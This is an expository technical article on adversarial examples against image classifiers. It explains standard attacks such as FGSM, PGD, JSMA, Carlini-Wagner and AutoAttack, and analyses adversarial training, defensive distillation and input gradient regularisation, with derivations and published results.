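# Defensive distillation and input gradient regularisation: how they work, how robust they are to adversarial examples, and what they cost to train

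## Adversarial examples, the attacks that find them, and adversarial training

Defensive distillation and input gradient regularisation are two methods of training image classification networks, both intended to make them resist adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly, often by too little for a person to notice, so that an ordinary network gives it the wrong label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and most defences proposed since then have failed.

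Defensive distillation and input gradient regularisation both aim to make the network's output less sensitive to its input. Neither trains on attacked images, as adversarial training does, and adversarial training is the standard against which researchers compare other defences. Defensive distillation stopped the attacks known at the time but gave almost no protection against later attacks designed to defeat it. Input gradient regularisation does protect a network, though less well than adversarial training with several attack steps, and it takes less computation to train.

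### Classifiers, losses and two kinds of gradient

A classifier, for present purposes, is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights $\theta$. It takes an image $x$ and returns one score per class. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which people read as probabilities, and the class with the largest is the network's answer. Dividing the logits by a number above 1, the temperature, before the softmax makes the probabilities more even.

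Training requires a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near 1, and about 2.3 when a ten-class network spreads its probability evenly.

This loss depends on the weights and on the image, so it has two gradients. The weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased separately with the image held fixed. Training changes the weights in many small steps against this gradient. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, gives the corresponding rate for each pixel value, with the weights held fixed. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives in neural networks, can compute either gradient. Most attackers depend on the input gradient, which ordinary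 training does not use.

Four collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in grey, 28 × 28 pixels.
- SVHN: digits from photographs of house numbers, in colour, 32 × 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels.
- ImageNet: larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which most networks take in at 224 × 224 pixels.

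### How large a change, and who is making it

Researchers commonly use one of three norms to measure how much an attack changes an input. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. None of these matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but a test needs a limit that everyone can check.

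That limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale this range to 0 to 1, so budgets are often written as fractions of 255. The convention for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 brightness steps. The convention for ImageNet is 4/255. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and budgets there go as high as 0.3.

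Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on another network, perhaps one trained for the purpose, and uses it against the target. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

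*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under any change within a stated norm and budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might lower it, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. This hardly matters for undefended networks, whose measured robust accuracy can already be close to zero. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports results for a Swin Transformer, a modern type of image network, that classified 84.19% of unmodified ImageNet images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 0.00% with a budget of only 1/255, which is one brightness step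 per value.

### Why small changes add up

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers in all. Suppose that every entry of the input gradient has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that the attacker may shift each value by 8/255, or about 0.031. The worst thing to do is to raise each value whose gradient entry is positive and lower each value whose entry is negative, so that every shift pushes the loss up. To first order, which means treating the loss as a straight line close to the image, the total rise is

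$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If the network had given the correct class a probability of 0.9, its loss rises from 0.105 to about 1.07, and the probability falls to 0.34, low enough for another class to be rated more likely. A random shift of the same size would typically change the loss by only around 0.017, more than fifty times less, because the rises and falls mostly cancel.

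The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which makes it for a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the worst change within an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ moves the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even when $\epsilon$ is fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. As evidence, they cited the success of an attack built on the linear approximation.

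### Four attacks

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the input gradient once and takes a single step of the full permitted size along its signs:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier, this is the worst possible change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network's loss is curved, so one long straight step can overshoot or miss a better direction, but it usually still fools an undefended network. At the same budget, a deeper network classifying all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong.

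Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single step with several short ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget. A number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-3 is PGD with three steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks they studied, but it is less safe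 for networks whose gradients are misleading.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) works in the L0 norm, changing a few pixels by large amounts. Papernot and colleagues introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The attacker uses it to calculate, for each pair of pixels, how much raising them would increase the target class's score and how much it would lower the combined score of the other classes. The attacker sets the pair with the largest product of these two effects to an extreme value, then recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the label flips or the number of altered pixels passes a set limit. The procedure is greedy, so it never reverses an earlier choice. The derivatives can be those of the logits or of the softmax probabilities.

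Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Rather than do the most damage within a fixed budget, their attack searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen class $t$, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\big).$$

The function $f$ compares logits rather than softmax outputs. It is positive while another class has a higher logit than the target, and it falls as the target catches up. Setting $\kappa$ above zero requires the target's logit to exceed the others by a margin, which gives adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and causing the misclassification, and the attacker finds a good value by binary search. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of search, each with up to 10,000 optimisation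 steps. This makes the attack slow, but the changes it finds are tiny. On one ImageNet network, they could cause errors by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The choice of $f$ can matter as much as the length of the search. Of the seven candidates for $f$ that they tried, the best needed changes about a third the size of those the worst needed.

### AutoAttack

With so many attacks and settings to choose from, the authors of a new defence could easily, and quite innocently, test it with one that was too weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two common faults in PGD as people were using it. One was the fixed step size: the loss stops rising after a few steps, and running the attack for longer doesn't help. The other was the cross-entropy loss itself. Written out in terms of the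 logits, its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so each term is close to zero, even though the logits may be as sensitive to the image as ever. Computer arithmetic then rounds the result to zero, which leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. This is one form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein showed it on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero in almost every entry. Just dividing its logits by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, made PGD work far better.

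AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients can't stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

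Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the basic version gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. That result largely explains why AutoAttack became the common test. It also helped that AutoAttack takes fairly little compute and that two groups that run it get comparable numbers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, adopted it as its standard.

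Scionis and colleagues object that an AutoAttack score at one budget reveals little about other budgets, and that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it came to the true worst case. They compared it with the best result from a larger pool of attacks. In the L-infinity norm, AutoAttack scored above 98% of that result on every one of 30 defended models. This supports using it for comparisons in that norm, but nearly all the models were adversarially trained, and a fixed set of attacks can't replace one designed against a particular defence.

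### Adversarial training

If an attack is a search for the change that raises the loss most, a defence can train the network to keep the loss low after that search. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big).$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's job, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attacker comes up with. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and their labels. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD stands in for the solution. One update of the weights goes as follows:

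1. Take a batch of training images and add to each a random change within the budget.
2. Run the changed images forward through the network, compute the loss, and run backward to get the input gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ along the sign of its gradient entry, and pull back any value that has left the budget.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the chosen number of PGD steps is complete.
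5. Run the resulting images through the network with their original, correct labels, compute the weight gradient, and update the weights.

Adversarial training then discards the attacked images. The next time the same photograph comes up, the search starts again against a network that has since changed. Each step of the search adds a forward and a backward pass, and less compute-intensive defences are designed to avoid this extra computation.

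Adversarial training treats the attacked images as fixed when updating the weights, although the images depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss function is smooth and the inner problem of finding the worst attack is solved exactly. Neither condition holds for common networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They rely instead on experiments in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

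The strength of the attack used in training matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples, which cut the error under FGSM attacks on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, networks trained this way learn to handle only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and have no robustness against PGD. So they trained with seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The network kept 45.8% accuracy under their hardest white-box attack, PGD with 20 steps. Transfer attacks were weaker, leaving accuracy at 64.2% when the adversarial examples came from a separately trained copy of the network and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unmodified images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

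Later testing roughly confirmed those numbers. An early RobustBench leaderboard listed their network at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below the original figure, and an undefended network at 0.00%.

Adversarial training is still the standard against which other defences are compared. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) describes it as having consistently withstood attacks adapted to it, and identifies the computation it requires as the remaining problem. In the RobustBench figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 and the best ImageNet model 62.12% at 4/255. Both are adversarially trained networks with *MeanSparse* (2024), an add-on applied after training. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, but adversarial training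 is still in use. The four main ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were all adversarially trained with PGD-3 at 4/255.

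## How defensive distillation trains a network

Defensive distillation adapts an older technique, distillation, which engineers use to make networks smaller and cheaper to run.

### Distillation as compression

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to replace a large network, or an average of many networks, with a small one. They trained the small network on the probabilities that the large one gave each class for each image. These probabilities are called soft labels, whereas a hard label names only the correct class. For a photograph of a BMW, the hard label is "car", while the soft label also shows that "garbage truck" would be a much more likely mistake than "carrot", although both have very low probabilities.

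These low probabilities are a problem for training. A network might put the chance that one handwritten 2 is a 3 at one in a million and the chance that it is a 7 at one in a billion, and reverse the two figures for another 2. That says something about the shapes of the two digits, but numbers so close to zero have almost no effect on the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

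$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and logits of 8, 4 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. At $T=20$ the same logits give 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The order of the classes, and so the network's answer, stays the same, but the second and third classes have a substantial effect on training. The small network trains at the same high temperature, then runs at $T=1$ when in use.

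On the 10,000 MNIST test images, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at $T=20$. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. The network still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they corrected one parameter, its bias for the missing class. The soft labels for the other digits had evidently conveyed a lot about what a 3 looks like.

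### Training the same network twice

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept most of this procedure but changed its purpose. They wanted robustness rather than a smaller network, so they gave the second network the same architecture as the first. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the images and their hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
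2. Run every training image through this network, still at temperature $T$, and record the resulting probabilities as the image's soft label.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same images, using the soft labels as targets and the same temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The defender can then discard the first network. Papernot and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 100. The method doesn't require generating attacks, and classifying an image takes no longer than before. They wanted a defence that left the architecture unchanged, reduced accuracy only slightly and didn't slow the network down in use. They also considered penalising the network's derivatives directly, which is the idea behind input gradient regularisation, but rejected it because they expected it to make training worse and to constrain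 the network only very close to the training images.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, explain that the temperature is returned to 1 to make the network's predictions more confident. This changes the probabilities, and with them the derivatives that many attackers use to search for adversarial images, but not the predicted class. An image that fools the second network at $T=1$ therefore also fools it at $T=100$.

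Papernot and colleagues gave three arguments for why the procedure should make a network more robust. They presented the analysis as a first step towards a theory, not a proof, and each argument has a gap.

### Soft labels and similar classes

Suppose someone writes a 7 so badly that it looks like a 1. The first network might give it a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1. While a hard label would train the second network to treat the image as certainly a 7, this soft label lets it learn that the two digits resemble each other.

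The two kinds of label lead to different losses. With a hard label for class $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, which keeps falling as $p_y$ approaches 1, so training always rewards more confidence. With a soft label $s$, the loss is

$$-\sum_i s_i \log p_i,$$

which is lowest when every $p_i$ equals $s_i$. Papernot and colleagues argued that this prevents the network from fitting individual training images too tightly, and that it should therefore behave more consistently on images near them.

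Whether soft labels help depends on why adversarial examples exist. Carlini and Wagner point out that if these examples lie in "blind spots" left by a highly nonlinear network that has overfitted its data, less overfitting might remove them. If they exist because networks are too close to linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, there is little reason to expect soft labels to help. Papernot and colleagues seem to have been undecided about the cause. They didn't compare their method with traditional ways of reducing overfitting because, they said, adversarial examples are not a traditional overfitting problem.

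Training on soft labels did not make the network less confident once the temperature was back at 1. Papernot and colleagues measured the average probability their CIFAR-10 network gave the correct class, counting every wrong answer as zero. It rose from 71.85% after distillation at $T=1$ to 81.06% after distillation at $T=20$. The $T=20$ network classified 81.39% of the test images correctly, so it must have given its correct answers an average probability of more than 99%.

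### An ideal second network would equal the first

There is a more basic difficulty, which Papernot and colleagues raised themselves. The loss that the second network minimises splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i s_i \log p_i = H(s) + \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, p).$$

$H(s)$ is the entropy of the soft label, which measures how evenly the label's probability is spread across the classes, and it doesn't depend on the second network. The other part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second network's probabilities $p$ are from the label $s$, and is zero only when the two are identical. Perfect training would therefore give a second network that computes the same function as the first and is exactly as easy to attack.

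High temperatures don't avoid this. Write $z_i$ for the second network's logits and $v_i$ for the first's. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$ is $(p_i - s_i)/T$. When $T$ is much larger than the logits, $e^{z_i/T}$ is close to $1 + z_i/T$. If each network's logits also add up to zero, then, as Hinton and colleagues showed, the derivative for $K$ classes is approximately

$$\frac{z_i - v_i}{K T^2}.$$

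This is zero when the two sets of logits agree. So at high temperatures the second network learns to match the first one's logits, no matter how uniform the soft labels look.

Papernot and colleagues replied that real training is imperfect because it learns from a limited number of images and only approximates a solution to a non-convex problem, where the search can settle on a poor solution. They reported that the second network was more robust to attack in practice than the first.

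Later work supports the claim that copies are imperfect. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled networks into others of identical architecture. With a small network and handwritten characters, the second network agreed with the first on over 99% of test images, given enough training data. With a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement was far lower, even when they added artificial images. They attributed much of the gap to optimisation, because the second network failed to match the first even on the images it trained on. The second network was sometimes more accurate than the first, whereas an exact copy would have had the same accuracy.

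A second network that copies the first imperfectly could be more or less robust than the first. Stanton and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy on ordinary images, so their results give no reason to expect it to be more robust. If the copy were perfect, any protection would already be present in the first network, which was trained at temperature $T$ on hard labels, and the soft labels would be unnecessary.

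### The Jacobian argument

In JSMA, attackers use the Jacobian, a table of derivatives, to choose which pixels to change. If these derivatives are small, a small change to the image should have little effect on the probabilities. To explain the effect of temperature, Papernot and colleagues derived how the derivatives depend on $T$.

Write $g = \sum_l e^{z_l/T}$, so that $p_i = e^{z_i/T}/g$, and write $\partial_j$ for the derivative with respect to pixel value $x_j$. The quotient rule gives

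$$\partial_j p_i = \frac{g\,\partial_j e^{z_i/T} - e^{z_i/T}\,\partial_j g}{g^2}.$$

Differentiating each exponential brings out a factor of $1/T$ and the derivative of a logit. Collecting terms gives

$$\partial_j p_i = \frac{p_i}{T}\Big(\partial_j z_i - \sum_l p_l\,\partial_j z_l\Big).$$

Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, raising $T$ shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, because each entry contains the factor $1/T$ and because $T$ divides the logits inside the exponentials.

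That is true when $T$ is large, but not in general. With the logits 8, 4 and 0 again, if a pixel raises the first logit at a rate of 1 and doesn't change the other two, the formula reduces to $p_1(1-p_1)/T$.

| Temperature | Probability of the top class | Derivative of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.0023 |

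The derivative more than triples between $T=1$ and $T=2$ before it starts to fall. At $T=1$ the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that they barely change with the pixel, and a slightly higher temperature makes them more sensitive to it. The factor $1/T$ outweighs this effect only when the probabilities are nearly even.

A more serious problem is that the logits don't stay fixed. A network trained at temperature $T$ can cancel the division by making its logits $T$ times larger. Its probabilities and Jacobian at temperature $T$ are then the same as those of an ordinary network at temperature 1. Training with cross-entropy on hard labels tends to enlarge the logits in this way, because confident correct answers lower the loss at any training temperature. Carlini and Wagner later measured logits in a distilled network that had grown by nearly a factor of $T$.

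Temperature also affects how training proceeds. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) combined a theory of early training with experiments on image and text classifiers. They found that a network at temperature $T$ initially learns as though its learning rate were $T^2$ times smaller, or 400 times smaller at $T=20$. The best learning rate for their CIFAR-10 networks rose in proportion to $T$, and temperature strongly affected accuracy on new data. Two networks trained at different temperatures therefore end up with different weights, so a formula that changes $T$ but holds the logits fixed can't predict how their sensitivities compare.

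The last step of the procedure sets $T$ to 1 before anyone uses the network, which removes the factor that was supposed to make the derivatives small. Papernot and colleagues argued that training had already encoded the lower sensitivity in the weights, which this step doesn't change. They called this an intuition that matched their experiments and wrote that it needed further formal analysis.

The intuition is right only if training at a high temperature makes the logits change more slowly with the image, relative to the gaps between them. An attacker has to close the gap between the top logit and another one, and multiplying all the logits by a constant scales that gap and its rate of change by the same factor. The Jacobian formula doesn't show that training at a high temperature lowers the rate relative to the gap. Small derivatives of the probabilities at $T=1$ don't show it either, since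 a very confident network has them anyway, as the first row of the table illustrates.

### The stability argument

The remaining argument comes from learning theory. A training method $A$ is stable if replacing one item in its training set hardly changes the result. More exactly, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ of size $n$ that differ in one item, and for every example $z$,

$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)| \le \varepsilon(n),$$

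where $\ell$ is the loss of the trained model on $z$ and $\varepsilon(n)$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. Papernot and colleagues relied on a theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. If a method is stable and also comes close to the lowest possible average loss on its training set, then it generalises, meaning that its expected loss on new data approaches the best achievable.

They then argued that, with a suitable temperature, versions of the first network trained on $S$ and $S'$ give nearly the same soft labels to every image. They concluded that distillation is stable and that, because it also minimises the training loss, the second network generalises well.

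The weak step is inferring similar networks from similar labels. The definition concerns the finished model's loss, and similar training labels don't guarantee similar losses. If the logits stay moderate, a high temperature makes any two sets of soft labels similar, because all the probabilities approach $1/K$. On Papernot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the average top probability was 0.72 at $T=1$ but only 0.11 at $T=40$, barely above the 0.10 of a uniform guess. But at such temperatures the second network learns to match logits, and raising the temperature may not make the logits of the two first networks any more similar.

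Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one, and that such results are hard to obtain for deep networks. Even a proof would not have settled whether the network was robust, because generalisation concerns new images from the same source as the training images, while an attacker chooses images to cause errors. Their undefended MNIST network classified 99.51% of the test images correctly, yet targeted attacks on it succeeded 95.89% of the time.

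### Is it the labels or the temperature?

Papernot and colleagues tested whether the similarity information in the soft labels mattered by training the MNIST network with uniform label smoothing instead. The correct class gets a target of 0.9 and each of the other nine gets 0.01, so the labels are softened but don't indicate which digits resemble each other. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time, compared with less than 1% against the distilled network. Papernot and colleagues attributed the difference to the relative information between classes. They also mentioned a separate test by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, in which label smoothing gave partial resistance to FGSM, and suggested that smoothing might be enough against simple attacks but not against iterative ones.

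The control rules out the explanation that any softening of the labels is enough to stop JSMA. It doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity information, because the distilled network was also trained at a high temperature, and Papernot and colleagues don't mention raising the temperature for the smoothed one. Their other results suggest that temperature mattered more. When they distilled at $T=1$, the second network still learned from the first one's probabilities, but JSMA succeeded 91% of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, because soft labels for MNIST at $T=1$ are almost the same as hard labels.

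A better comparison would keep the high temperature and drop the soft labels. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) did this in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, although they weren't studying distillation. They trained networks on hard labels at various temperatures and attacked them at temperature 1, which amounts to the first and last steps of defensive distillation without the two in between. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0% after training at $T=1$, 0.56% at $T=10$, 91.09% at $T=30$ and 94.29% at $T=100$. Accuracy on unmodified images didn't fall.

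The 94% is almost certainly not true robust accuracy, since the best network on RobustBench reaches only 75.28%. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack with the same budget, the $T=100$ network's accuracy was 37.32%, and Xuan and colleagues state that the protection doesn't hold against targeted attacks. The experiment does show that training at a high temperature can make a network appear far more robust without soft labels or a second network. Because the network and attacks differ from those of 2015, it doesn't prove that soft labels contributed nothing to the 2015 results, but it makes them a much less likely cause.

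Papernot and McDaniel, two of the method's inventors, acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that newer attacks could evade the original version. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network trains on hard labels, then processes each training image about 20 times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of its neurons on each run. The variance of the logits across runs measures the network's uncertainty. The new label divides the probability between the correct class and an added "outlier" class, which gets a larger share when the first network was less certain. All other classes get zero, so the label no longer shows which digits look alike. The second network trains on these labels with an added penalty computed from its logits. On MNIST it classified 97.28% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 98.41% for the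 same architecture without the defence.

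## How input gradient regularisation trains a network

Input gradient regularisation adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the input gradient. The optimiser then updates the weights to reduce both the loss on the training images and the sensitivity of that loss to their pixels. Researchers proposed the idea more than twenty years before defensive distillation, for purposes other than defending against attacks.

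### From generalisation to defence

Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network that made fewer mistakes on characters it had not seen in training. They reasoned that a small change to the input should cause only a small change in the output, so they added a term computed from the network's Jacobian to the usual loss. They called the algorithm double backpropagation and presented it again in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). At the time they had to work out the extra derivatives by hand. According to Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, this and slow hardware limited them to networks with two hidden layers.

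Researchers have since reinvented the method several times, often without knowing of the earlier work. Varga and colleagues, for example, found the 1991 paper only after they had a working version of their own. In their experiments, penalising input gradients served its original purpose by making image classifiers more accurate, most clearly when there were few training images.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, were the first, or among the first, to use the idea as a defence against attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes theirs as perhaps one of the earliest defences of any kind. They wanted to penalise the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs but found that this took too much computation. Instead they penalised the derivatives of each layer with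 respect to the layer before it, which they could do with standard backpropagation. Attacks on their convolutional MNIST network still succeeded every time, but the average distortion required rose from 0.095 to 0.106, while the error on unmodified images rose from 0.9% to 1.2%.

In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) used the attacker's optimisation problem to derive a penalty on the gradient of the loss. They approximated the penalty, rather than computing it exactly, by training on images shifted along the gradient.

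In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez went back to exact double backpropagation and tested it as a defence. Papernot and colleagues had mentioned and rejected this option when they introduced defensive distillation, and Ross and Doshi-Velez believed nobody had yet analysed how well it worked. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) credits Gu and Rigazio with an earlier, related objective and mentions several others published at about the same time as the 2017 paper.

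### The objective and its weight

Ross and Doshi-Velez minimised, over the training images,

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second is the sum of the squared entries of the input gradient, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$ chosen by the person training the network. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. As $\lambda$ grows, training produces a network whose loss is higher on the training images but changes less around them. If $\lambda$ is far too large, the total is lowest when the network ignores the image, since a constant output has an input gradient of zero. On SVHN, the most heavily penalised networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez were about equally accurate on attacked and unmodified images, and even milder penalties slowed training.

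The best $\lambda$ has to be found by experiment. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks over a range of values and kept the value whose network was most accurate on FGSM examples transferred from another network, provided that it remained at least 97% as accurate on unmodified validation images. A value chosen against a single-step transfer attack may not be the best against PGD.

Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not directly comparable. Only some authors square the norm, and some write $\lambda/2$ for $\lambda$. The pixel scale matters even more. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every entry of the input gradient is 255 times smaller for the same network, and the squared penalty is about 65,000 times smaller.

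A network can reduce this penalty by making its logits change more slowly with the image, which is what a defender wants. It can also become very confident in its correct answers, which shrinks the input gradient even if the logits stay as sensitive as before. The same effect can stall PGD.

Lyu and colleagues considered this dependence on confidence an advantage, because the penalty has little effect on images that the network already classifies well. But it is also a risk for a defence, because a network could lower the penalty just by becoming more confident and remain easy to attack. The MNIST networks that Ross and Doshi-Velez trained don't seem to have done this. They gave higher probabilities than ordinary networks did to the classes they didn't predict, whereas distilled networks gave those classes probabilities near zero.

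### Deriving the penalty from the worst attack

The choice of norm follows from what the attacker may do. Let $g = \nabla_x L$ be the input gradient at an image $x$. For a small change $\delta$, a first-order expansion gives

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta.$$

The attacker wants the $\delta$ that makes $g \cdot \delta$ as large as possible within the budget $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. Hölder's inequality states that $g \cdot \delta \le \|g\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p$ whenever $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some choice of $\delta$ always reaches this limit. The worst rise in loss is therefore

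$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} g \cdot \delta = \epsilon \, \|g\|_q.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. Besides the L2 and L-infinity norms, this brings in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Suppose an image has only two pixels, its input gradient is $(3, -4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| Norm limiting the attack | Worst change | Rise in loss | Norm to penalise |
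|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | L1, here 7 |
| L2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | L2, here 5 |
| L1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | L-infinity, here 4 |

An L-infinity attacker can move every pixel by the full budget, and each pixel's change raises the loss in proportion to the size of its gradient entry. The worst change is the FGSM step. An L2 attacker does the most damage by moving along the gradient, and an L1 attacker by putting the whole budget into the most sensitive pixel.

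Adding the worst rise to the loss gives the training objective

$$L(x) + \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q,$$

which Lyu and colleagues derived in 2015 and Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, stated as a lemma. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, give the same result but print the factor in front of the norm as one divided by the budget. That is a slip, since a larger budget must allow a larger rise. The whole derivation depends on the loss being nearly straight between $x$ and $x + \delta$, and how much a small gradient guarantees when it isn't is a separate matter.

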